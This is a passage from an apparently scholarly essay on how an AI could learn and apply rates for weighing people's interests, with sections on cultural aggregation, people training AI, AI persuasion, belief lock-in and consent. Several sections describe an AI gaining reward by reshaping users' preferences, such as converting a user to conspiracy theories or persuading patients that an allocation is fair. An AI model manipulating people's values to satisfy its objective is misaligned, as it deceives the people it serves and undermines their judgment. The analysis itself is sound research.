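The first two rows differ only in whose weight the AI averages, which is the same problem that Narens and Skyrms's couple had. The third row avoids this problem because multiplying gives the same answer whichever way round the rate is stated, but it still counts the two cultures equally. If the first culture has nine million members and the second has one million, counting people instead of cultures would lower the rate from 1.73 to 1.12, and Adam would get 55. If the second culture consists of two nations with the same customs, counting each nation separately would raise the rate to 2.08, and Adam would get 81.

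The AI can't apply both cultures' rates to the same 100, even though applying each rate locally sounds more respectful. It can only divide the fund between the cultures, as in the fourth row, and decide how much each one controls. If it divides the fund in proportion to donations and the first culture gave 80 of the 100, Adam gets 58 instead of 70.

Local rates work better when the cultures have no decisions in common. The AI could use 1 to 1 for families in the first culture and 3 to 1 for families in the second. Some people in each culture would then live under a rate they reject, but the AI would at least have clear instructions. Local rates are not enough when the AI has to choose between the cultures. Suppose an hour of nursing would bring 10 units of utility to an elder in the first culture or 8 units to an elder in the second. If the AI writes the second culture's weights as 3 and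 1, the second elder's gain counts as 24 and that elder gets the hour. If it writes them as 1 and 1/3, the gain counts as 8 and the first elder gets it. Both versions keep the 3 to 1 rate within the second culture, but they differ in how much its members count relative to everyone else, which neither culture's norm specifies.

The Nash bargaining solution needs no comparison rate, but its result depends on the status quo, as it did for Mira and Tom. In the last row, the two cultures are the bargainers, and each judges a split by its own weighted sum. If the fund repeats last year's split when they fail to agree, the first culture will refuse any change from an equal split, because it already has what it wants, and the second will refuse any change from a split of 90 and 10.

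The Nash solution also gives each party the same bargaining strength. A culture with nine times as many members could ask for nine times the influence, and the AI could grant it by raising that culture's gain to the ninth power before multiplying the two gains. If the AI does this for the first culture, and neither culture gets anything when talks fail, the rate drops from 1.62 to 1.10.

Each method therefore also needs to weight the cultures against each other. The weight may be a number of votes, a share of the budget, a choice of units or an exponent in a formula. Using equal votes or equal shares because they look neutral is also a choice of weight.

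The AI might try to learn this weight too. *Moral Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2022) studied how far the concern of 64,000 people in 60 countries extends beyond those close to them. It found large differences both within and between countries, almost entirely because people hold different moral views about how to treat different kinds of relationships. So the first culture might count everyone equally, while the second counts its own members double. The AI would then have two answers about how to weigh the cultures against each other, and would need another weight to combine them. If the cultures disagree about that weight too, somebody has to choose one that their norms don't supply.

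## How an AI changes the norms it learns from

An AI that learns a comparison rate from people's fairness judgments can alter the rate while trying to measure it, because it will often also be talking to those people, dividing things between them, or both. They may behave differently because they know it is learning from them, and what it says and does may change their minds about what is fair.

### Rejecting offers to teach an AI

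Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, used the ultimatum game to test whether people act differently when training an AI. In the first experiment, 213 online participants decided whether to accept proposed splits of $10. Each played 24 rounds, half with another person and half with an AI, and the offers ranged from $1 to $6. About half of the participants knew that their choices would train an AI that they would face in a later session for higher stakes, and a webcam icon on the screen reminded them of the training throughout. The others were told nothing about training.

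The trainers rejected more of the offers that the researchers classed as unfair ($3 or less) than the other participants did, but responded to higher offers in much the same way. Refusing $3 could cost a participant at most 15 cents, because the bonus was 5 per cent of their earnings from one randomly chosen round.

To test whether the trainers just wanted a more generous opponent in the later session, Treiman and colleagues ran a second experiment with 335 people and added a group whose AI would play only against others. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people who expected to face their own AI, and both groups rejected more than people who weren't training an AI. The test statistics imply a gap between trainers and non-trainers of roughly 0.4 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.6 to 0.7 in the second. With a gap of 0.6, the average trainer would reject more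 unfair offers than about 73 per cent of non-trainers.

The change also outlasted the training. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments. The researchers invited participants back to play again and told them that no AI would learn from their choices this time. People who had trained an AI earlier kept up their new behaviour, which the researchers interpret as a habit.

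It isn't clear what motivates the trainers. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool suggests that they may just be following a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without thinking about the consequences. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) tested this in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* by having people train an AI that would later respond to either their own proposals or someone else's. Trainers who expected to make proposals to the AI had two selfish reasons to accept low offers, since accepting would earn them money now and teach the AI to accept their low offers later. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, so they seem to have relied more on intuition than calculation.

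### What the AI would learn from them

Suppose the lowest offer Adam normally accepts is $3 out of $10, but he holds out for $4 when he is training an AI. An AI that looks for the lowest whole-dollar offer he accepts will infer a split of 7 to 3 from his ordinary play and 6 to 4 from his training play. The rate in favour of the proposer drops from about 2.3 to 1.5, although nobody has changed their mind about how much the two players' interests matter.

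Binmore's indices are supposed to describe how people settle their ordinary dealings, so the training data are too egalitarian for that purpose. Watching Adam once he no longer thinks he is training anything might not recover the old rate, because he may have kept the habit. The second figure could still be seen as the better one, because Adam may be showing the AI the standard he believes in rather than the treatment he puts up with.

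Other data could be biased in the opposite direction. Treiman's participants responded in much the same way to human and AI proposers, but *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* found that people facing an AI made choices that lowered payoffs in all five of its games. An AI that learned from how people treat it might underestimate how considerate they are with one another.

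People have a reason to mislead an AI when the rate it learns will determine what they get. Suppose ten villagers tell an AI how to split a relief fund between the elders and everyone else, and all ten think the right ratio is 1.5 to 1. If they answer honestly and the AI averages their answers, the elders get 60 per cent. If the four elders each answer 4 to 1 instead, the average rises to 2.5 and the elders get 71 per cent. If the AI used the median, the rate would stay at 1.5, but only while the people who exaggerate are a minority.

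Even a spectator has a stake if they expect an AI to apply the same rate to everybody. Treiman and colleagues also cite research on cases where misleading a program is harder for some groups than for others. In such cases, the people who can do it easily would have the most influence over a learned rate.

Each update gives people another chance to adapt to the AI. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (2024) models people who adapt to one version of a program before the next version judges them. An AI that relearned every year its rate for comparing people's interests would be learning from people who had spent a year getting used to the previous rate.

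### How far AI advice moves people

Some experiments have found that a short conversation can change moral judgments a lot. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their views and four with a control chatbot. The persuasive chatbot moved their ratings in the intended direction, whether stricter or more lenient, by between 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations. Two weeks later the effect had grown to between 1.0 and 2.1. The control conversations had no effect, and participants didn't notice the attempt to persuade them. Their views on punishment, however, stayed the same. I would want to see effects this large replicated in a bigger sample, especially since they grew after the conversations ended.

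*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) tested younger and older adults on two trolley dilemmas. After reading an AI's counterarguments, 32 per cent reversed their judgment about diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several, and 37 per cent reversed their judgment about pushing someone in front of it. The AI may not have caused all of these reversals. When Keswani and colleagues repeated their questions about kidney patients, people changed 6 to 20 per cent of their answers without hearing any argument.

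The best evidence about decisions with real stakes, however, comes from *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), which found that neither AI nor human advice changed how much participants gave to charity. This evidence is also the most relevant to comparison rates, because participants had to weigh their own interests against other people's. They entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of it to give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The experiment involved 572 people, including the human advisers.

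A military field study, *Robots in the moral loop*, found that robots influenced moral choices as effectively as human advisers did, but that people often moved back towards their original preferences after hearing different advice. It concluded that isolated recommendations are unlikely to change anyone's moral priorities permanently.

People who use an AI every day get its advice repeatedly, though. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged 300 times whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, each time seeing a slightly biased AI's answer after giving their own. When the AI disagreed, they switched to its answer 33 per cent of the time. The participants had little reason to care about the answer. Most people care more about fairness, so a rate for comparing interests might be harder to change.

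An AI can also affect norms by agreeing with people. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) includes a task in which participants divided money between a winner and a loser without being sure whether performance or luck had decided the result. In the transcripts, the AI repeatedly told participants who favoured the winner that their view was understandable or consistent. Responses like this may make both meritocrats and egalitarians surer of what they already think, though they won't turn a meritocrat into an egalitarian.

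An AI could also change people's norms without saying anything about fairness. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught* reports that people can come to dislike unequal offers by learning what somebody else prefers. No AI took part, but an assistant that always divides things in the same way would give people many chances to learn its preferences. How an AI treats people may matter too. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* describes earlier experiments in which people who had dealt with an unfair algorithm were less willing to punish an unfair person afterwards. Those experiments had no fair algorithm for comparison, so dealing with any algorithm might have had the same effect. If the finding holds, it matters for Seabright's account of fairness, which depends on people being willing to punish cheats even when doing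 so leaves them worse off.

### The lock-in hypothesis

These experiments study influence in only one direction. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) consider a loop in which a language model learns people's beliefs, repeats them to its users, then learns from the users again. They suggest that the loop will reduce the variety of people's beliefs and may entrench false ones.

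Their formal model has one AI and N − 1 people, all estimating the same unknown quantity. Each has a belief and a degree of confidence in it. In each round, people make new measurements with random errors. The AI combines the beliefs that people report, discounting each person's confidence by a factor λ₁, and announces the result. People then combine the AI's belief with their own evidence, discounting the AI's confidence by λ₂. They treat its belief as independent evidence, but it is partly based on what they told the AI earlier, so they count the same evidence twice.

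Qiu and colleagues prove that people will almost certainly fail to converge on the truth if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

Suppose there are 100 people and both factors are 0.2. If each person starts with one unit of confidence, the AI collects 100 × 0.2 = 20 units, and each person then adds 0.2 × 20 = 4 units to their original one. Their confidence is now five times as high, though no one has learned anything new. It keeps growing this way while new measurements arrive at a steady pace, so the measurements soon make almost no difference, and the group becomes certain of a value that reflects its early errors. If both factors are 0.05, each person gets back only 0.25 units, so the feedback shrinks with each round and everyone eventually finds the true value.

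With 100 people, the loop becomes dangerous once both factors exceed just 0.1. But Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people may put less trust in each member of a large group. If the AI treated everyone's reports together as only one person's evidence, λ₁ would be 1/100 and the product would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI more than themselves.

The model assumes that there is a right answer, but there may be no right comparison rate. If a rate is a convention, it can't be false in the way a belief about the shape of the Earth can. On Binmore's theory, though, a rate should drift when the available bargains change. People who had become too confident in the old rate would stop responding to those changes.

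Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents, each played by the small language model GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents began with opinions taken from a Reddit forum, on topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority", played by the same model. They believed it was an expert, but it had no information beyond what they had told it. By the end, the agents were near one extreme or the other on all four topics. On one topic they started out divided, with an average near 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and almost all finished around 0.9.

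This shows that language models playing people can lock in, which may not tell us much about people. The agents received no new evidence, and their instructions told them how much to trust the authority. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) suggests that herding is a weakness of groups of language models. It cites a study in which such groups lost diversity when they revised stories, while mixed groups of people and AIs kept a better balance between creativity and diversity. Another study it cites found preliminary evidence that opinions ended up less polarised in mixed networks.

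To study real users, Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They arranged the concepts in these conversations in a tree and measured diversity by how far apart on the tree the concepts in users' messages typically were. For concepts to do with morality, politics or religion, the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three of the site's switches to a new model version that the researchers had enough data to test.

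The other results are less consistent. Over the whole period, the diversity of these concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1 per cent of users and controlled for differences between them. All six estimates pointed to lower diversity after an update, but only two were statistically significant. They say they aren't certain why the drops occur, and call for randomised experiments.

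Habit is one possible explanation. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) found in a large set of chat logs that users settle into a narrow range of ways to use a chatbot. Such logs can't show whether people do this because it is efficient or because they never discover anything better. A narrower range of topics also doesn't imply a narrower range of opinions, since two people who only ask about inheritance tax may disagree about whether it is fair. I think the WildChat results are a good reason to run the experiments, but weak evidence that rates for comparing people's interests are already becoming fixed.

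### Objectives that reward influence

An AI may also have a reason to change people's norms. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob hates the idea, so the first theory scores −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. If the AI plans over at least three rounds and adds up Bob's ratings at each moment, it gets the highest total by converting him.

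An AI that tries to make decisions people consider fair could have the same incentive. If patients dislike the way it allocates hospital appointments, it could find a better allocation or persuade them that the current one is fair, and persuasion may be easier. The AI could do this without wanting power over anyone, as long as it learns during training that it can change people's standards.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI whose users' preferences can change. The table restates them for judgments of fairness.

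| Judgments the AI tries to satisfy | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The ones people hold at each moment | The AI may gain by making people easier to satisfy |
| The ones people hold at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so the AI has an even freer hand |
| The ones people held at the start | Old judgments can get locked in |
| The ones people would have held without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on those judgments |
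| Current ones, provided the AI leaves their development unchanged | The AI may be unable to do much at all |
| Current ones, looking only one step ahead | Some influence pays off immediately, and the AI is less capable |
| One set that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| Every set people could come to hold, each of which must prefer the result to inaction | Inaction may be the only choice that qualifies |

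Carroll and colleagues show that an AI that serves people's original judgments can still change them, even though it gains nothing directly by doing so. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants more than anything to be a poet but would hate the life if he had it. An AI that served this ambition would encourage him to write, and so turn him into someone who wished it hadn't. They also compare the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback to the second row, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

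The approach in the last row is the most cautious, but it still doesn't supply a rate. In the earlier flood example, donors from one culture wanted to split the fund 50–50 between Adam and Eve, and donors from the other wanted to give Adam 90%. Suppose these are the only two views that people could come to hold. If the money would otherwise go unspent, people with either view would prefer any split between those two to inaction, so the AI has no basis for choosing among those splits. If the money would otherwise be split 50–50, the AI can't change the split.

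### A norm that stops moving

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose a society weights the interests of elders and younger people at 2 to 1 but is moving towards 1 to 1, closing 5 per cent of the remaining gap each year. Then it adopts an AI that learned the rate when it was 2 and never updates it. Besides following the old trend, people now move 10 per cent of the way towards the AI's rate each year. If h is this year's rate, next year's is

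h′ = 0.9[h + 0.05(1 − h)] + 0.1 × 2.

Retraining the AI every year on the current norm instead would replace the 2 at the end of the formula with h.

| Years | No AI | AI frozen at 2 | AI retrained every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.60 | 1.75 | 1.63 |
| 20 | 1.36 | 1.70 | 1.40 |
| 50 | 1.08 | 1.69 | 1.10 |

With the frozen AI, the norm stalls near 1.69, where the old trend lowers the rate by about 0.034 a year and the AI raises it by the same amount. The norm would still stall, at 1.17, if the AI's influence were much weaker and people moved only 1 per cent of the way towards its rate each year. With yearly retraining, the AI is never more than a year behind, so the gap keeps closing, at 4.5 per cent a year instead of 5.

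The model treats a society as a single number, although people in every country disagree about fairness. It assumes that the AI's pull is constant, but people might get used to the AI, or resent it and move the other way. The destination could also change, as it would on Binmore's theory if new bargains became possible. We can't tell from the experiments above whether 10 per cent a year is realistic. An estimate based on the charity experiment would be near zero, while one based on the experiment with 53 people would be much higher.

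The model also assumes that the AI does not affect the 5 per cent trend. In Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' simulations, norms became more impartial because people made friends outside their own group. If an AI took over the dealings in which such friendships begin, it could slow the trend even if it always knew everyone's current views.

### Keeping the norms free to change

Retraining is the obvious remedy, and the illustration suggests that it doesn't have to be very frequent. If developers retrained the AI every ten years, the gap would still close at an average of 2.8 per cent a year. The data they use matters more than how often they retrain. If nine-tenths of the evidence each year came from the AI's own previous rate, for example because people had used the AI to write their answers, yearly retraining would close only 2.1 per cent of the gap a year.

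In Qiu and colleagues' model, however, retraining is part of the problem, because the AI learns from views it has already influenced. The two models differ because mine leaves out people's confidence in their views. In my model, people drift towards the AI's rate but remain just as open to whatever was changing the norm before. If hearing their own views repeated makes people surer of them, the norm could stop changing even though retraining keeps the AI up to date with it. Carroll and colleagues raise a similar concern that people whose preferences an AI has already locked in may express the same preferences again when it retrains.

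Retraining also does nothing to preserve differences between groups. Suppose one community's rate is steady at 1 and another's at 3, and a shared AI uses their average of 2. If both rates move 10 per cent of the way towards 2 each year, they will be 1.65 and 2.35 after ten years. Their average stays at 2 throughout, so retraining the AI would change nothing. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) simulated 100 authors writing with a shared language model, and retraining the model on their writing made diversity fall faster and further. Adapting the model to each author helped, and full personalisation left three times as much diversity as none. The simulation represented abstract features of language, though, not views about fairness.

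An AI could therefore learn separate rates for separate communities. *Culturally-attuned AI* recruited 190 White and 110 Latino adults in the United States to play a cooperative cooking game, and trained agents to reproduce each group's level of altruism. This would stop one group's norms from displacing another's, but it could also keep the differences between them from changing. The AI would keep applying a group's old rate to anyone it treats as a typical member. Qiu and colleagues add that adapting an AI to each user only replaces one big echo chamber with many small ones. By their formula, an AI with a single user is less prone to lock-in at any given level of trust, since N − 1 is then 1, but people may trust an assistant that knows them well much more than one that serves everybody.

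Developers could instead limit how much an AI influences people, by forbidding it to argue about fairness or requiring it to present several views. This would help against persuasion, but people also copy what they see. If an AI divides the chores, the appointments and the relief money, people will learn a rate from its decisions even if it never explains them. A stricter limit, like the one in the fifth row of the table above, would require developers to know how norms would have developed without the AI.

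The best way to find that out would be to keep some decisions free of AI advice. Developers could choose households or villages at random, let them settle disputes without AI, and compare their rates with everyone else's every few years. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) questions whether a human baseline free of AI still exists. People in the chosen villages would have friends elsewhere who use AI, and Treiman's results suggest that habits learned with an AI can persist without it. But the comparison only requires two groups with clearly different exposure to AI.

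Developers could also measure how strongly their AI influences people by adapting the experiment in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026). Participants answered 20 moral dilemmas alone, discussed them a week later with a chatbot that favoured either moral rules or good consequences, and answered them alone again two weeks after that. Using questions about dividing money instead could produce an estimate to replace my 10 per cent, though a single discussion wouldn't show the effect of years of use.

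Long experiments can be less precise when the AI also adapts to the user. According to *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), precision depends on how strongly the user responds to the model, multiplied by how strongly the model responds to the user. Longer conversations give more precise estimates if this product is below 1, but if it is above 1, the noise grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. This condition resembles Qiu and colleagues' condition for lock-in, and it suggests that the strongest feedback loops may be the hardest to measure.

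### Who supplies the rate

An AI could speed up a change in norms as easily as it could stop one. Suppose its developers notice where the society in the illustration is heading and immediately set the AI's rate to 1. The gap then closes at 14.5 per cent a year, and the society takes between four and five years to get halfway, instead of nearly fourteen. Some people would welcome this, but the developers would have to be right about where the norm was going, and the faster it moved, the less time people would have to find out whether the new rate suited them. The speed of the change also doesn't settle the moral question of whether the old rate deserved to last any longer.

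The developers could also choose where the norm settles. If they set the AI's rate to 3, the norm reverses direction and settles at about 2.38. An AI that later studied this society would find people who sincerely believed that elders' interests should count for more than twice as much as anyone else's. It could not tell from their judgments that the belief came from a setting in an earlier AI.

Schulz warns of a similar risk with utility scales. In Schulz's simulation, the scale came from one founding family, but in a more complex society a multinational corporation or government agency could supply it and make people more or less satisfied with their situation to influence what they buy or how they vote.

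Suppose a company gives its warehouse staff an assistant that keeps describing night shifts as a minor nuisance. If the staff really come to mind night shifts less, an AI that compares interests will assign them more of these shifts and be correct by its own measure. But it will assign just as many if the staff have only learned to describe their feelings more mildly, and then it will be wrong. The company would see the same answers in its staff surveys in both cases.

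## Whether evolved rates have authority

Suppose an AI has correctly learned that people in a society treat one unit of an elder's utility as equal to three of anyone else's, and no company or earlier AI has interfered with that rate. This doesn't explain why the AI should use the rate to divide anything. Binmore faces the same problem because he wants societies to use their everyday sense of fairness for large reforms.

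### Binmore's plan for reform

In a passage that Ślepowroński quotes, Binmore hopes that people who want a fairer society will use the original position to plan it, but says this will work only if they use it for large purposes as they already do for trivial ones. Reformers therefore have to keep the rates people already apply. Binmore has little patience with philosophers who tell everyone how they ought to compare people's interests.

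The plan can easily seem to rest on one claim when there are really three:

- People do use these rates when they judge what is fair.
- Reforms that ignore the rates will fail, because people won't accept a change as fair if it seems unfair by the standards they are used to.
- The rates ought to govern.

Binmore asserts the first two and denies that anything could establish the third. He writes that he has "no source of moral authority at all", and that everyone else is in the same position. He regards his own hopes for a better society as accidents of his upbringing. He therefore advises starting from the rates people already have only if the aim is for them to accept a reform as fair.

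The evidence for the first claim is mixed, since people's choices often fit rules that involve no rate. The second claim covers only reforms that people accept because they seem fair, and an AI that controls a budget may not need anyone to accept its decisions. The claim also matters mainly for people who can block a reform, and the people most disadvantaged by a rate often cannot.

Binmore's own examples show this. He doubts that campaigning against slavery would have achieved anything in the ancient world, since even Aristotle believed that barbarians were slaves by nature. He has the same doubt about calling for women's emancipation in the time of Spinoza, who argued that women were naturally inferior. He thinks reformers should work out which changes are feasible before they ask which would be best.

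Suppose an AI that distributes grain in an ancient city learns from the citizens that one unit of a citizen's utility counts as much as ten of a slave's. It has learned the rate correctly, and a proposal to count everyone equally might well have failed. A reformer who thinks abolition is hopeless can keep quiet and wait, since the difficulty of changing a norm is a reason to choose carefully when to challenge it. But that difficulty isn't a reason to apply the norm. The AI has to hand out the grain, and if it does so at 10 to 1, it is helping to run the system.

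### Judgments that adapt to power

Binmore accepts that the rates reflect a society's power structure. He doesn't regard this as a defect, because he thinks fairness evolved to balance power. His critics regard it as a defect for various reasons.

According to Ślepowroński, the economist Mozaffar Qizilbash argues that Binmore defeats the purpose of the original position. Rawls designed it to keep status from influencing the principles of justice, but Binmore lets status influence them through the rate for comparing people's interests. A woman of Spinoza's time could pretend not to know whether she will turn out to be the husband or the wife, but she would still have grown up believing that a wife's interests count for less, and she would bring that belief into the original position.

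*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) raises a similar worry about AI. People's preferences may adapt to oppressive surroundings, and the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones. If an AI asked the wife what was fair, she would answer sincerely, and the AI might mistake her answer for free agreement.

The best reply is that everyone's judgments have adapted to something. If the AI ignores the wife's answer, it has to use somebody else's view of what her interests are worth, which is not obviously better. It could still look for signs of adaptation. If wives with their own income mostly reject the rate and wives without one mostly accept it, dependence is a likely reason for the acceptance. The AI would then have reason to doubt the rate, but it still wouldn't know which rate to use instead.

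The philosopher Christoph Schmidt-Petri objects to the indices themselves. According to Ślepowroński, he points out that Binmore's "egalitarian" outcome may have very little to do with equality of anything, whereas a classical utilitarian would set the indices equal.

But equal indices have no meaning until someone chooses the units. In the flood example, an equal split of the money gave Adam and Eve 50 each. If Eve's house costs twice as much to repair, an equal amount of repair requires about 33 for Adam and 67 for Eve. Both splits treat the two people equally, so Schmidt-Petri's utilitarian also needs a way to compare their interests that equality alone doesn't provide. This is a good objection to treating equal weights as a neutral default. It doesn't support the evolved rate much, because the need to choose a unit is no reason to let past inequalities of power determine it.

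### From chores to whole societies

Ślepowroński himself objects that Binmore ignores his own warnings. Binmore has written that generalising from small, close-knit groups to a whole society is highly misleading. He also suggests that people who cooperate in laboratory games that reward selfishness are confused, because they are using fairness outside the setting in which it evolved.

A rate that makes sense for washing-up might be out of place in a pension system. Binmore's lecture describes a similar mismatch. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz once saw an inexperienced baby jackdaw go through all the motions of bathing, which make sense in water, on a marble-topped table.

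Ślepowroński adds that Binmore doesn't explain what using fairness on a larger scale would involve, such as which taxes to raise. Binmore also doesn't compare fairness with the other ways large societies coordinate, including prices, laws and authority. In a disaster, for example, people tend to rely on a chain of command.

Binmore could reply that people judge taxes and pensions by their sense of fairness, whether or not it evolved for that purpose, and will resist policies that seem unfair to them. That is a good reason for reformers to find out what the rates are, but a weaker reason for an AI to use them to calculate everyone's pension.

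Ślepowroński would rather have local groups use their own sense of fairness for the things they share, and have higher-level bodies handle large public goods, courts and basic rights by other means. Under this arrangement a household assistant could use the household's rate, but a tax authority's AI wouldn't adopt it.

A local group could entrench something like a caste system, so Ślepowroński wants the higher level to guarantee basic rights, transparency and the freedom to leave. Setting these guarantees involves another comparison of people's interests. If a village's rate would give Eve 5 units out of 100 and the law guarantees her 20, the lawmakers have decided, contrary to the village's view, that the extra 15 matter more in Eve's hands than in the elders'.

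### What changes when an AI applies the rate

In some foraging societies, according to Binmore, people keep shares fair by tolerating theft. If Eve thinks Adam has more than his fair share of food, she may grab some of it, and if the rest of the group agree with her, he can't do anything about it. Anyone who can win over the group can therefore correct a bad division. An AI that controls the food store could take this away by keeping the store locked even when the whole group sides with Eve.

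An AI also applies a rate much more consistently than people do. Suppose village councils choosing between an elder and a younger person for one clinic place pick the elder 55 per cent of the time. An AI could correctly learn that elders have a slightly stronger claim, and then give the place to the elder every time. Younger people's share of these places would fall from 45 per cent to zero, although nobody's opinion of them had changed.

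*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk about algorithmic decisions, draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. It argues for making such decisions partly random. In the clinic example, a lottery that gave the elder a 55 per cent chance would restore the old pattern, but somebody would still have to decide how strong each claim was.

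People may also not know that an AI is using a rate. Binmore thinks people are mostly unaware of their own rates too, but in a village they can at least see who got what and complain to the person responsible. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares the annotators who help train language models to judges, because they decide what abstract principles mean and which one takes priority when two conflict. Its analysis of two training datasets shows that annotators rank principles implicitly, with very little scrutiny. A rate for comparing people's interests could get into a model the same way, without anybody writing it down.

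### Consent, disclosure and appeal

If evolution can't give a rate authority, perhaps the agreement of the people who live under it can. Mira and Tom might agree that their assistant should count one of her units as three of his. But Mira holds the lease, and if Tom would have to move out for refusing, his agreement gives the rate very little authority. It would give the rate more if the assistant alternated the cleaning between them until both accepted another arrangement, because Tom could then refuse without losing anything. Someone still has to choose the interim arrangement, though, and alternating also implies a rate.

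Telling people the rate and where it came from would be a harder test. The philosopher Cyril Hédoin, whom Ślepowroński quotes, argues that people who accept Binmore's account of their fairness judgments no longer have a clear reason to think those judgments justified. Suppose the AI's operator announces that the AI counts elders' interests three times as much as anyone else's, and that the custom dates from when elders owned all the land. People might then reject the rate, which would show that the AI had been relying on their ignorance. Or they might keep it because elders are frail, a reason that doesn't depend on who owned the land.

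The announcement would also have to include the rule and the units. An index of 3 gives Adam more under the proportional rule and less under the weighted utilitarian rule, so anyone who knew only the number couldn't tell whether it helped him.

Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, holds that AI systems must meet a standard of public justification when they help run society's basic institutions. By that standard, the operator would owe people reasons for using the rate even if the AI had learned it accurately.

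A right to appeal would give Eve something in place of the freedom to grab food. It would work well for factual mistakes, such as the AI recording a man of 40 as an elder. But if she thinks the rate itself is wrong, a tribunal that applies the same rate will turn her down every time. The tribunal needs the power to change the rate, and someone has to decide who sits on it.

Seth Baum, who studies the ethics of AI, argues more generally that someone must decide whose ethical views count before an AI can combine them. Suppose the ancient city has 40 citizens who favour a rate of 10 to 1 and 60 slaves who favour 1 to 1. The median view is 10 to 1 among citizens but 1 to 1 among everybody. Better learning methods can't help an AI that has asked only the citizens. Asking everybody won't help either if the slaves have come to accept the citizens' rate, which was Qizilbash's worry.

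In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) examine three ways to give AI systems values: surveying the public, training on human feedback, and writing the system a constitution. They conclude that on questions where people reasonably disagree, none of these gives enough reason to think an AI's answers are right, or gives those answers enough political legitimacy.

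*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that any rules for settling competing claims raise the question of who sets them. It favours principles that come from fair public deliberation and that people actively endorse. Deliberation also requires deciding who takes part, but people can at least argue about that decision, which they can't do if an AI is learning from their chores without their knowledge.

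### Letting people vote on the result

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI to divide money in the way that would win the most votes. In each round of their four-player online game, one "head" player received 10 coins and the three "tail" players each received the same amount, between 2 and 10. All four players decided how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent before a redistribution rule divided it among them.

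The researchers first trained neural networks to play and vote like people. They then trained an AI to design a rule that these simulated players would vote for. Finally, real players in the UK and the US tried two rules for ten rounds each and voted for the one they wanted to use in a last, paid game.

| Rival to the AI's rule | How it shared the fund | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 66% |
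| Libertarian | In proportion to coins contributed | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | By the fraction of their own coins that players contributed | 55% |
| Rule trained on selfish simulated players | Mostly to tail players in unequal groups | 57% |
| Human referees | As former players chose, after training and with £2 for each vote they won | 63% |

The AI's rule mostly rewarded players for the fraction of their coins they contributed, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half. In the most unequal groups, it won 47 per cent of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which was not reliably different from half.

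A vote counts the same however much the voter has at stake. A change that gave each of the three tail players one more coin and took six from the head player would probably win by three votes to one. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the risk of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggest adding protections for minorities, which would require deciding how much a minority's losses should count. Voting would not help Mira and Tom, because each would vote for the other to clean.

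Voting also doesn't remove the influence of power. When the three tail players each had fewer coins than the head player, the rule trained on selfish players paid the tail players most of the fund. That should have made it popular with three of the four voters, but the head player soon stopped contributing, which left everybody worse off.

The head player's power is easy to see under the liberal egalitarian rule. Suppose the tail players receive 2 coins each and contribute both of them. If the head player contributes all 10, each tail player gets back 6.4 coins. If the head player contributes nothing, each gets 3.2. The head player has only one vote but can halve everyone else's income, so a rule has to keep the head player contributing if it is to be popular. Power affects the result by limiting which outcomes are possible, much as it does with Binmore's indices.

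Koster and colleagues say their results don't support "AI government". They see their method as a way to design policies that people would then decide whether to adopt.

### Choosing without knowing your position

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) proposes that people choose principles for AI from behind a veil of ignorance. They would choose general principles rather than answers to particular cases. Gabriel expects them to choose different principles for a consumer product than for an AI that helps run schools or hospitals. He also thinks concern for the worst-off would push them towards more equal outcomes.

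*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea in five studies with 2,508 people. Each participant joined a group of four whose members harvested trees from better or worse fields. The participant chose whether an AI assistant would help the members with the worst fields or collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the best fields. Only some participants knew which field they had when they chose. The other group members were computer programs, but participants were told this in only one study.

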